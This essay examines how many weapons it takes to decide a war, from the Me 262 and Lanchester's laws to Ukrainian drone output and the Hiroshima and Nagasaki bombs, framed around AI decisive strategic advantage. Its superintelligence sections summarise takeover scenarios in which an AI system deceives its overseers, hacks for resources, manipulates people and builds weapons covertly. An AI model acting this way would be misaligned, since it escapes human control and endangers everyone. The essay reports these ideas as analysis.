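# When a Few Weapons Decided the Outcome and When Mass Production Was Needed

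## The question and its terms

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and within days the Japanese government offered to surrender. Russia and Ukraine now use millions of drones a year against each other, and their war goes on.

Military historians have long asked why a few weapons seem to have been enough in some wars while others required millions. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that a sufficiently advanced AI system would invent new weapons, and that whoever commanded those weapons could overpower everyone else. How soon that could happen, and whether anyone would notice beforehand, depends heavily on whether a few of the weapons would be enough or millions would be needed.

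### Enough against whom, and by when

A unit is one device that its owner can count and use, such as a bomb, an aircraft, a codebreaking machine or a drone. Units are decisive if they change who wins a conflict, when it ends, or on what terms, compared with what would have happened without them. This is hard to judge because nobody can rerun the war without the weapon. By this definition, a weapon that hastens the end of a war already won is decisive, but one that kills many people without changing the winner, the date or the terms is not.

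The decisive quantity of a weapon is the smallest number of units that is decisive against a given opponent within a given time. Because it depends on the opponent and the deadline as well as the weapon, neither the atomic bomb nor the drone has a single decisive quantity.

The opponent matters because it determines the target set, which is everything the attacker must destroy, read, block or threaten for the effect to be decisive. A small country with one port has fewer targets than a continental power with hundreds of factories. Opponents also adapt by jamming radio links, dispersing their forces or changing their cipher settings. Any such countermeasure reduces what each unit achieves, so the attacker needs more units. The deadline matters because the opponent may use the time to build the same weapon, and because a long campaign brings attrition, the steady loss of units in use, which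 new production must replace.

A disagreement about the Soviet Union shows how much the number of weapons needed can depend on the opponent. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few early atomic bombs and quickly replenishing its stock. Lumifer doubted it. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, a great deal of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so Lumifer thought that losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it, even if the bombers got through. Nobody can settle the point, but both were talking about the same bomb that the United States had used on Japan, and they disagreed about how much damage a different country could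 withstand.

That case also had a real deadline. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, as Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how advanced AI might let one actor dominate the rest. Both sides knew the period would be short, because a Soviet programme was under way with the help of spies. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before it ended. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic weapons, a stock of bombs that might have been enough earlier would no longer have sufficed.

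### Units used, units built and the effort behind them

"How many did it take?" can refer to the number of weapons used, the number built, or the industrial effort behind them, and the answers can differ greatly. The number built includes spares, test models, weapons lost on the way to the front and those still in storage. The industrial effort includes the factories, workers, materials, electricity and money that production requires.

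The drone war in Ukraine provides figures for use, production and effort. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) gives a daily count that would come to about 3.2 million a year if it held; on one day in October the count passed 10,000. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's output at 10 million drones of all kinds a year and set a target of 20 million. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros in 2026 to buy 9 million drones, or roughly 3,300 euros each. Much of the industry had to be built first. OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, counted 41 new companies in the Ukrainian sector in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024.

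Each count can also mislead. Ukraine's defence minister expected the armed forces to have received 3 million FPV drones (small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) by the end of 2025, according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. The ministry claimed 819,737 successful strikes confirmed by video for the same year, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is between three and four drones delivered for every confirmed hit. The ratio is rough because the strikes include those by reusable bomber drones and because units carry stocks over from one year to the next.

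Capacity also differs from output. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, well over twice the deliveries of 2025. The number used also differs from the number needed. OSW reports estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. Most of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to want them large. Even if the figures are accurate, the answer to "how many drones?" ranges from 0.8 million to 10 million, depending on what one counts and in which year.

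A weapon used in small numbers may still require a large industry. The United States used two atomic bombs in the war and had built three, counting the device it tested in July 1945, but building them took enough workers to fill entire new towns.

The decisive quantity is the number of weapons used, or the number ready for use where a threat is enough. Whether someone can reach that number in time depends on the industrial effort, which is easy to confuse with the decisive quantity itself.

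### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Efforts that openly aim to build one have multiplied, as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion. What the owner of such a system might gain is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that KatjaGrace summarises as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

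A decisive strategic advantage, in the sense of one that allows world domination, requires much more than the ability to win a single war. Japan in August 1945 was one country, with its navy mostly sunk and its cities burnt. World domination would mean overcoming every rival power, along with any that might arise later. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, since it could require safety from all existing and future attacks. It also treats the advantage as relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The number of weapons needed to decide a war also depends on the opponent and the date.

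An actor with such an advantage could form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Pimpale finds this too vague to test and substitutes a narrower criterion. An actor has the advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while its own development continues. The attacker then only has to shut down rival laboratories and weapons programmes and survive their owners' retaliation, rather than defeat every army. If a rival has nuclear weapons, the forces it could retaliate with may be the largest part of the target set.

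A superintelligence's deadline for producing the weapons is roughly the length of its owner's lead. In Bostrom's historical examples, as KatjaGrace summarizes them, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a project only slightly behind in time could be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Pimpale expects systems built like today's language models to progress more slowly, taking months to years to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with several projects advancing together and none massively ahead. On that view, the leader would have to build enough weapons before a close competitor had its own.

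### What follows from a small number or a large one

Suppose a workshop can build ten units of a new weapon a month. It finishes in about two weeks if the decisive quantity is five, but needs more than forty years if it is 5,000. To finish sooner, its owner must build many more workshops and find machine tools, materials, power and labour for all of them. Most of the time from invention to dominance is then spent building an industry.

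Even when the decisive quantity is one, a new weapon takes time to develop. Critics whom Pimpale summarises point out that it may require large amounts of power and slow physical experiments as well as intelligence, and that it may fail when first used in the field. These obstacles come before the first unit, and needing a large number adds to them.

The question also matters for secrecy. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which rivals would neutralise if they found out. His example of a covert capability is a secret drone swarm in the hands of an AI company. The example is awkward because a swarm large enough to matter would need suppliers, buildings and test flights, all of which a government could notice. Bostrom made a related point about AI projects, that it might be easy to monitor very large ones but hard to trace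 small ones whose founders planned for secrecy from the start.

A large programme can sometimes be kept secret. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed more than a hundred thousand people, yet its purpose stayed hidden from most of the world, though not from Soviet intelligence. But a builder who needs thousands of units has to hide the work for longer and in more places. Rivals who notice in time can prepare countermeasures, start programmes of their own, or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Pimpale discusses, predicts that states that believed a rival was close to a decisive advantage would have a strong incentive to sabotage its AI project before the rival gained it.

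The number also affects who could win. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's post, argued that new technologies rarely give small groups such an advantage, because a technology is useful in proportion to the scale at which its owner can deploy it. A small group usually does better by selling the technology, which then spreads. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought this too strict, since a project might need to overpower only a well-chosen fraction of the world, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

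Both men were measuring resources, which is the right measure if the weapons that matter are needed in large numbers. If three copies of a weapon were enough, the size of the team's budget relative to the world's would be much less informative.

### A state with a superintelligence, and an AI system on its own

A state or other actor that controls an AI system, or the AI system itself, might try to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues sort experts partly by which of these they fear. The group they call the dominance doctrine expects the first state or other actor that builds superintelligence to keep control of it and use it to neutralise all opponents easily. A second group, the extinction doctrine, largely agrees about the speed and power of the technology, but expects humans to lose control of it and the AI system itself to take over. A third group, the replacement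 doctrine, doubts that AI will produce any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

The weapons expected under the dominance doctrine vary widely. Amadori and colleagues list cyberattacks that might disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, bioweapons, defences against weapons of mass destruction, massive drone swarms, and automated industry with vastly greater production capacity. A cyberattack might need only one working program. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) they cite, writes of billions of drones, and of robot factories that could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. People who share the doctrine can therefore disagree about how many weapons dominance would require.

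A state begins with arms plants, test ranges, a budget and the legal power to requisition more. It can produce a large decisive quantity if its lead lasts long enough. It can also work in the open, since a visible and credible weapon may force others to back down without being used. Pimpale thinks that usually only nation-states can hold such public capabilities. But a state may refuse to use the weapon that needs the fewest units. In Pimpale's example, a terrorist group might accept a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few, but no democracy would consider it.

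An AI system acting on its own begins with no factories. *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the reading-group series, sets out the stages of the takeover scenario from Bostrom's book, in which the system improves itself, prepares covertly while pretending to be nice, and only then acts openly. The abilities that would matter most include hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure; economic productivity, to earn money; social manipulation, to win human support; and technology research, to create military force. Most of these are ways to get things a state already has. Every purchase or theft during the covert stage also risks discovery, so the system has a strong reason to prefer weapons that work in small numbers or that it can make without a conspicuous factory.

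Some cases fall between the two. Pimpale asks how long an actor would need to control a superintelligence to win, and imagines a rogue employee who controls it for a few hours or the leaders of a military coup who control it for a few days. The coup's leaders might have arsenals at hand, while the employee would have almost nothing except what the system could do over a network.

An AI system also does not have to own the factories it uses. Commenters under KatjaGrace's post argued about the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where, as JoshuaFox put it, a few hundred men conquered a large empire, twice. Another reader objected that the number was far higher, because local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, since known for his forecasts of AI progress, answered that an AI system would have the same kind of help. Its takeover might look like a world war between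 human factions in which it advised one of them on strategy, and that faction would bring its own arms industry.

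## How to calculate the number needed

Suppose an attacker must destroy 300 bridges within 30 days. Each of its aircraft can fly one sortie (a mission out and back) per day, and half of the sorties destroy a bridge. One aircraft then destroys about 15 bridges in 30 days, so the attacker needs about 20 aircraft.

The same reasoning works for other weapons. Let M be the number of targets, q the chance that one sortie arrives and succeeds, and r the number of sorties each unit can make before the deadline. The number of units needed, N, is about

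N = M / (q × r)

A missile or an FPV drone destroys itself in use, so r is 1, and the same 300 bridges would take 600 of them. Such weapons can still be cheaper. An army could buy more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, according to Davis (2025) in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. If only one drone in ten succeeds, destroying 100 tanks takes about 1,000 drones, which cost less than eight Javelins. Davis puts the drones' advantage at 13 to 1 for the same money, assuming the Javelin never misses.

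The formula also assumes that the attacker can see which bridges are still standing and sends the next sortie only to those. An attacker who cannot see the results must assign several sorties to every bridge in advance. If half the sorties succeed, five per bridge would leave about nine of the 300 standing. For a better than 90% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker needs 12 per bridge. That is 3,600 sorties instead of 600, and 120 aircraft instead of 20.

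### Losses, and what a better weapon changes

So far every aircraft has survived the month. If each sortie carries a 5% risk of losing the aircraft, the chance of surviving all 30 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 21%. Many aircraft are gone before they have made their 30 sorties. With p for the loss rate, the average number that each one flies is

S = (1 − (1 − p)^r) / p

which comes to about 16 here. Putting S in place of r raises the fleet from 20 aircraft to about 38. A longer campaign helps only up to a point, because an aircraft that runs a 5% risk each time makes 20 sorties on average even with no deadline at all. The attacker would still need about 30 aircraft.

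Repairs have a similar effect. If the enemy rebuilds five bridges a day, the attacker must fly ten sorties a day to keep them out of use and replace an aircraft every two days for as long as the campaign lasts.

A better weapon can change any of these terms, but the savings differ greatly.

| Change to the example | Aircraft needed |
|---|---|
| None (300 targets, half of sorties succeed, 30 sorties, 5% losses) | about 38 |
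| Twice as many sorties before the deadline | about 31 |
| Losses cut to 1% per sortie | about 23 |
| Every sortie succeeds | about 19 |
| Each success destroys ten targets | about 4 |

Better guidance raises q, but q cannot exceed 1. A weapon that already works half the time can therefore at most double its success rate through perfect accuracy, while a drone that works one time in ten could improve tenfold. Stealth and armour reduce p, and they also raise q if the enemy would otherwise have shot the aircraft down before it reached the target.

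Reliable engines and quick refuelling raise r, which also depends on where the aircraft are based. *No Dominant Strategy*, a planning study by the American think tank CSBA, uses a simple model of sortie rates to compare 15 ways of basing the same kind of uncrewed combat aircraft during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

M can shrink the most. A larger explosion may destroy ten targets at once, and an attacker who can cut off a region's electricity may not need to hit its factories one by one. A weapon meant to be decisive in very small numbers usually has to reduce M in a similar way, or be reusable so quickly that r becomes very large.

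### The Me 262 in 1945

The German Messerschmitt Me 262 was the world's first operational jet fighter. It was 70 to 100 miles per hour faster than the best conventional Allied fighters, and American commanders feared it (*The Coming of the German Jets*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987). General Jimmy Doolittle thought that by the summer of 1945 the Luftwaffe would have enough jets to stop deep American bombing raids. Germany had built more than 1,400 by the end of the war.

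Very few Me 262s fought at any one time, so r in the formula was tiny. The Luftwaffe had accepted more than 1,200 by the end of April 1945, but its front-line units never held more than about 180, according to Alfred Price in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*. The jets never flew more than 58 fighter sorties in a day. Engines had a nominal life of 25 hours when mass production began, spare parts failed to arrive, and some pilots had only about a hundred hours of total flying time.

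Those 58 sorties, on 31 March 1945, were also the jets' most successful. Price credits them with destroying 14 bombers and two fighters for the loss of four jets. Those 16 aircraft were less than 1% of the Allied aircraft over Germany.

A rough calculation shows how many jets might have been enough. Suppose the Allies would have given up daylight raids if they lost a tenth of their bombers in each one. They sent about 1,460 that day, so the jets would have had to shoot down 146. At that day's rate of 14 bombers shot down in 58 sorties, this would have taken about 600 sorties. The Luftwaffe's day fighter units held 143 of the jets in early April. At the same ratio of sorties to aircraft, 600 sorties would have required about 1,500 jets at the front, more than Germany built in the whole war. A force that size would also have lost about 40 jets in each such battle, and the factories had been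 delivering about 36 a week at the start of the year.

The tenth is only an assumption, but even if it were half that, about 750 jets would still be needed, five times as many as the day fighter units had. Price reaches the same conclusion from the history, calling the idea of a war-changing Me 262 "an impossible dream".

Price makes one exception, for the fifty or so jets that Hitler wanted to use as fast bombers against Allied troops coming ashore in France. He thinks fifty fighters over the beaches would have made no decisive difference, but fifty fighter-bombers might have caused the landing at Omaha Beach to fail. The aircraft and the number are the same in both cases, but the target shrinks from the Allied air forces to one crowded beach during a few hours. His own evidence makes this doubtful, because the jets flew 55 bombing sorties against British troops near Cleve on 14 February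 1945 and did little damage. In any case, the engines were not ready in time for the landings.

The estimate of 1,500 jets is weak because it applies the loss rate from a day with 58 jets to a day with 600. Escort fighters facing 600 jets would have had to divide their attention, so each jet would probably have run a smaller risk. When both sides are shooting, the loss rate depends on the numbers on each side, so it has to be calculated rather than assumed in advance.

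### Lanchester's linear and square laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out how to do this during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides. Let a be the number of enemy units that one unit of side A destroys per hour, and b the same for side B. Suppose that every unit can see its opponents and turns to a new one after each kill. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

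dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves a × A dA = b × B dB. Integrating both sides gives a quantity that does not change during the battle:

a × A² − b × B² = constant

If this is positive at the start, it stays positive, so B reaches zero first and side A wins. The fighting strength of each side is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law.

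A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. If ten units fight 1,000, each of the ten faces the fire of 100 enemies, while each of the 1,000 faces a hundredth of one enemy's fire. That is a 10,000-fold difference, so each of the ten must be 10,000 times as effective as an enemy unit to fight to a draw.

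The linear law applies when units know only the general area where the enemy is, as with artillery firing over a hill. A shell that lands somewhere in a crowded area is more likely to hit something than a shell that lands in an empty one. Losses then depend on the size of both forces:

dA/dt = −b × A × B

dB/dt = −a × A × B

(Here a and b measure how much damage such fire does for a given density of targets.) Division now gives dB/dA = a/b, so a × A − b × B stays constant, and strength is quality times number. The larger force still fires more, but it also offers more targets, so it no longer gains from spreading the enemy's fire. Ten units need to be 100 times as good as their opponents to match 1,000. The same law applies when fighters can only meet one on one, such as swordsmen in a narrow pass, where the extra men wait behind as replacements.

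Anyone who expects a few superior machines to defeat a large army in open battle should say which law they are assuming, because the advantage required of the new weapon could be a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold.

### Nine times better, three times outnumbered

The RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) considers how AI might affect the contest between quantity and quality, among others. It uses the Me 262 as its example of extreme quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report gives the Me 262 an advantage of roughly 9 to 1 in lethality over the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller-driven fighter. Under the square law, this offsets a numerical disadvantage of only 3 to 1, since three squared is nine.

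The real odds were much worse for the Germans. RAND's comparison reportedly uses 1,415 American sorties and 92 German ones. The German figure appears to combine two battles that Price describes, since 37 jets took off on 18 March 1945 and 55 on 10 April. The American figure is harder to confirm. Pumpkin (2025), a firearms forum post and therefore a weak source, quotes a passage that gives 632 escort fighters for 18 March. That would leave 783 for 10 April, which is plausible because Price counts more than 2,000 American bombers and escorts that day.

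By the unadjusted counts, the jets were outnumbered about 15.4 to 1. Under the square law, the jet would have had to be about 237 times as good as the Mustang (15.4 squared) to offset this. Its advantage was 9, which was too small by a factor of 26. Only 28 of the 37 jets on 18 March went into action, and leaving out the other nine raises the required advantage to about 290. Under the linear law, an advantage of a little over 15 would have been enough, and the jet would have fallen short by less than a factor of two.

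Nobody can measure the 9 to 1 figure directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Me 262 with 502 victories against 102 losses, or about 5 to 1, but those victories include slow bombers. The ratio of kills to losses also depends on how many aircraft each side has. In the square-law model, an aircraft nine times as good as its opponents destroys nine of them for each loss when the two sides are equal in number, but only three when it is outnumbered three to one.

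The American commanders had reached a similar conclusion in practice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Carl Spaatz wrote in March 1945 that overwhelming numbers of conventional fighters would have to counter the German technical advantage. One tactic called for as many as ten fighters to box in each jet, so that it could not escape without passing through somebody's gunsights. Under the square law, ten fighters that could all fire throughout the fight would match a jet 100 times as good as each of them. But most of the ten were there to block the jet's escape, so their real advantage was surely smaller.

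RAND's second example, as ScienceBlog describes it, sets 300 superior autonomous jets against 950 cheaper drones. The jets again have a 9 to 1 advantage in quality. Under the square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' strength is 950² = 902,500. The drones destroy all 300 jets and have about 304 left, which is the square root of the 92,500 difference in strength.

The swarm wins only narrowly in this example, although ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". If the jets were just over ten times as good as the drones, rather than nine, the battle would be a draw. At eleven times as good, the jets would win with about 89 left. Under the linear law, they win easily even at nine, with about 194 left. The example depends on every drone being able to find a target and fire at it throughout the battle, but 950 aircraft might get in each other's way.

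The argument about cost is more durable. RAND estimates that the price of one crewed Chinese J-20 would buy 4.7 robotic fighters resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. Under the square law, a side that spends the same money on the robotic fighters is at a disadvantage only if the enemy's aircraft are more than 22 times as good (4.7 squared). If an expensive aircraft is 9 times as good as a cheap one, it is worth buying only if it costs less than three times as much. Robotic aircraft also need no trained pilots and can be stored for years, like missiles, so a larger force need not cost more to keep.

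The RAND report suggests that 9 to 1 is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated peer. If so, no side could win an open battle against such a peer under the square law when outnumbered by more than three to one. But that ceiling comes from a single aircraft of 1945, which is weak evidence about weapons that nobody has yet designed, and the owner of a superintelligence might not be facing a peer. The report's argument about hiding is stronger. Even a superintelligent AI system cannot analyse information it does not have, so an opponent who sends out decoys and fake radio traffic can keep q low, however well the attacker's weapons work once they find a target.

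### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester's equations are popular partly because they are easy to solve, but the historical record gives them limited support. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports how often the smaller force won in two sets of battles, and finds that the ratio of forces did not predict success well in either. One reason, which the institute takes from an earlier analysis by Willard, is that a large battle consists of many smaller fights that do not all follow the same law.

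Numbers can matter even when a model based on them fits the record of past battles poorly, because commanders choose when to fight. An outnumbered commander who accepts battle often has good ground, better troops or surprise to compensate. The record does show that other factors can outweigh odds of two or three to one, but it is less informative about odds of 100 to 1, which few commanders accept willingly.

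Most battles also end long before one side is destroyed. In RAND's example, by the time the 300 jets have lost 90 (30%), the drones have lost about 250 (26%). The drones win narrowly if both sides would retreat after losing 30%, but the jets win if the drones' owner would give up after losing a quarter of them.

Lanchester also assumed continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets and shells each do a little damage. But missiles arrive in salvos, and the defender can shoot them down on the way. Davis describes a model that Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher, developed for missile salvos, and argues that it also suits drones. In Hughes's model, losses depend on how many accurate missiles get past the defence.

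Suppose that ten warships can each shoot down three missiles, and that one hit puts a ship out of action. The attacking ships each fire eight accurate missiles. Three attackers fire 24 missiles, and the defenders stop them all. Four attackers fire 32 and score two hits. A fifth attacker raises the total to 40 missiles and adds eight more hits, for ten in all, which is enough to disable every defender if the hits are evenly spread. A force half the size of its opponent can therefore win without a loss if it fires first. If the ten ships have equally good weapons and fire first, they may disable all five attackers before those ships can fire.

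Under Lanchester's laws, a force slightly below the number needed loses the battle but does heavy damage first. If the defence can intercept most incoming weapons, though, a force somewhat below that number may achieve nothing.

### When one side cannot be hit

All the laws for combat between two sides assume that both can shoot back. If side B cannot hurt side A, b is zero and A never shrinks. In the square-law equations B then falls by a × A every hour, and side A can destroy M targets within T hours if it has

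N = M / (a × T)

units. This is the formula from the bridges again, because a × T is the number of successes that one unit achieves before the deadline, which is also q × r. The ratio of forces no longer matters. Only the number of targets, the chance of success, the number of sorties and the time remain.

Ten invulnerable units facing 1,000 opponents need 100 successes each, and do not have to be 10,000 times as good as their opponents. If half of their sorties succeed, each unit must fly 200 sorties, which takes 200 days at one a day or 20 days at ten a day. A single unit flying ten sorties a day could defeat all 1,000 in 200 days if the enemy could not hide from it or otherwise counter it during that time.

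Hidden targets take much longer to destroy. If the attacker knows only their general area, each search finds fewer targets as fewer remain, and the number left halves at regular intervals. An attacker who destroys the first 500 of 1,000 targets in ten days will need about 66 days to get down to ten, and about 100 to get down to one. A plan that requires destroying every target therefore depends mostly on finding the last few.

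A weapon may also be out of the enemy's reach for only part of a fight. Davis calculates that one drone operator can attack an approaching M1A2 tank six times before the operator is within the tank's maximum range. If one attack in ten succeeds, one operator has a 47% chance of stopping the tank in that time, and two have a 72% chance. A tank that gets within range must still find the operators before it can fire at them.

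A weapon is invulnerable only if it is protected throughout its working life, along with its bases and supplies. At full speed the Me 262 could usually choose when to fight and when to leave, but it could not do so on the ground or for some minutes after take-off and before landing. Allied fighters therefore patrolled over its airfields, and on 7 October 1944 an American pilot, Urban Drew, shot down two of the jets just after they had left the runway. On 10 April 1945, Price writes, the Luftwaffe lost 27 of the 55 jets it sent up, many of them as they slowed to land, short of fuel. At that rate a jet would have made about two sorties before it was lost.

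## Two atomic bombs and the surrender of Japan

An American B-29 bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and another dropped one on Nagasaki three days later. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August and accepted the Allied terms on 14 August. No other weapon used in such small numbers seems to have decided so large a war.

The obvious explanation is that each bomb did as much damage as a fleet of bombers. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, an official body that studied the effects of the air war, estimated that causing the damage and casualties at Hiroshima with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons, and that Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons. By this estimate, the two atomic bombs equaled 345 bomber loads.

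But the United States already had the bombers, and on the night of 9 to 10 March 1945, about 280 B-29s set fire to Tokyo. *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* (Wellerstein, 2020) reports that the raid killed more than 100,000 people and left a million homeless. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of documents with commentary, puts the immediate deaths at 70,000 or more in Hiroshima and at least 39,000 in Nagasaki, with many more dying later. The fire raid probably killed more people in one night than either atomic bomb did on its first day.

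B-29s dropped 147,000 tons of bombs on the Japanese home islands during the war, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). The two atomic bombs did as much damage as another 3,300 tons of conventional bombs, or about 2% of that total. By July the bombers had burned more than 60 cities besides Tokyo, and Wellerstein sees no appreciable change in Japan's position on surrender as a result. If the atomic bombs did decide when Japan surrendered, the amount they destroyed is unlikely to be the whole reason.

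### The supply behind the two bombs

The order to attack, sent on 25 July, set no limit on the number of bombs. It went to General Carl Spaatz, who now commanded the American strategic air forces in the Pacific. Wellerstein (2018) points out in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that Spaatz was to deliver the first bomb after about 3 August and "additional bombs" as soon as the project staff had them ready. When forecasters predicted bad weather for 10 August, officials on Tinian, the island base from which the bombers flew, relied on this wording to schedule the second attack a day earlier without asking anyone in Washington.

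General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had already planned bomb deliveries for the rest of the year. His *Plan of Operations* (1945), dated 24 July, gave dates in August for the first three bombs. Six days later, in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, which deliveries would follow.

| Month in 1945 | Bombs expected |
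|---|---|
| August | 3 |
| September | 3 or 4 |
| October | 3 or 4 |
| November | at least 5 |
| December | 7 |

That comes to 21 to 23 bombs by the end of the year, and Groves expected output to rise sharply again early in 1946.

The third bomb had been scheduled for 24 August but was running early. On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that its last components could leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, and that crews could use it in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, according to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (2023). Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Groves then held back the shipment.

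The halt might not have lasted. On 13 August General John Hull, a war planner, telephoned Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, to ask how many bombs would be available if Japan fought on. Seeman estimated about three a month, and possibly seven in total by the end of October. Wellerstein (2012) prints long extracts from the call in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)* and dates the next bomb to 23 August, but Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* (2009) interprets Seeman as saying 19 August, which fits Groves's memo better. On the afternoon of 14 August Truman told the British ambassador that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. News of the surrender arrived soon afterwards.

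Almost nobody in Washington had planned on two bombs being enough. Just after the test in July, Groves told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, that a third would probably be necessary and perhaps a fourth. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, privately thought the atomic bomb would be enough to force a surrender. Army intelligence disagreed as late as 12 August, when it advised that if Japan kept fighting, atomic bombs would have no decisive effect in the next 30 days.

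FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) describes the official plan, which called for bombardment and blockade until November, then a landing in southern Kyushu and another near Tokyo the following March. The plan did not depend on atomic bombs. Hull wondered whether to keep dropping each bomb as it arrived or save them for the landings, where they might destroy a road junction or a division behind the beach. In that case, about a dozen might have been used.

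### Mass production of the material

A small technical team could assemble an atomic bomb on Tinian within days, but making the explosive material required an industry. One of the two materials, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so plants had to separate it using the tiny difference in weight between the atoms. The other, plutonium, forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor. Workers left the uranium in for about three months and then extracted the plutonium chemically.

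In April 1945 the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 47,000 operators and 32,000 construction workers, according to *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a report to Stimson (Groves, 1945). The plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, had about 6,500 operators, and its construction was essentially complete. About 6,100 people worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and made the weapon. Of these 91,600 people, 93% were at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the material.

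Truman put the cost of the atomic bomb project at two billion dollars when he announced the attack on Hiroshima. That is a billion for each bomb dropped, but most of the money had gone into plants that could keep producing. Divided among the 22 or so bombs that Groves expected by the end of 1945, the two billion comes to about 90 million dollars each, before running costs. Like a tank or aircraft factory, the project required an enormous investment before the first unit and much less for each later one.

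The rate of production also depended on the bomb's design. The Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. In April Groves expected only two of these in 1945, and then one about every 60 days. The Nagasaki bomb was an implosion weapon, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with ordinary explosives, and Groves hoped to have one every ten days from late August. On that timetable, if the implosion method had failed, the United States would have had one bomb in August and one more by the end of the year.

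According to Wellerstein, Oppenheimer suggested after the July test that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb could supply several implosion bombs instead. Groves refused because the change would take time, and he preferred one bomb in early August to several later. That preference makes sense only if he thought the first few bombs might be enough, or at least that an early start mattered more than a large stock.

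### The bombs still to come

Surrender could spare only what the Americans had not yet destroyed, so the pressure on Japan's leaders came from the bombs they still expected. That pressure depended on how many bombs they believed the United States had, which could be far from the true number. After the attack on Nagasaki, the United States had no atomic bomb ready for use and would not have one for more than a week.

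Japanese estimates of how many atomic bombs the United States could have ranged from a few to more than 100. According to Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007), Toyoda Soemu, chief of the Navy General Staff, thought the United States could not drop them at frequent intervals, partly because the radioactive material was hard to obtain. Kawabe Torashiro, deputy chief of the Army General Staff, knew something about atomic bombs and believed even the Americans could not produce very many. But Anami Korechika, the army minister, told his colleagues that the United States might have more than 100 and that the next target might be Tokyo.

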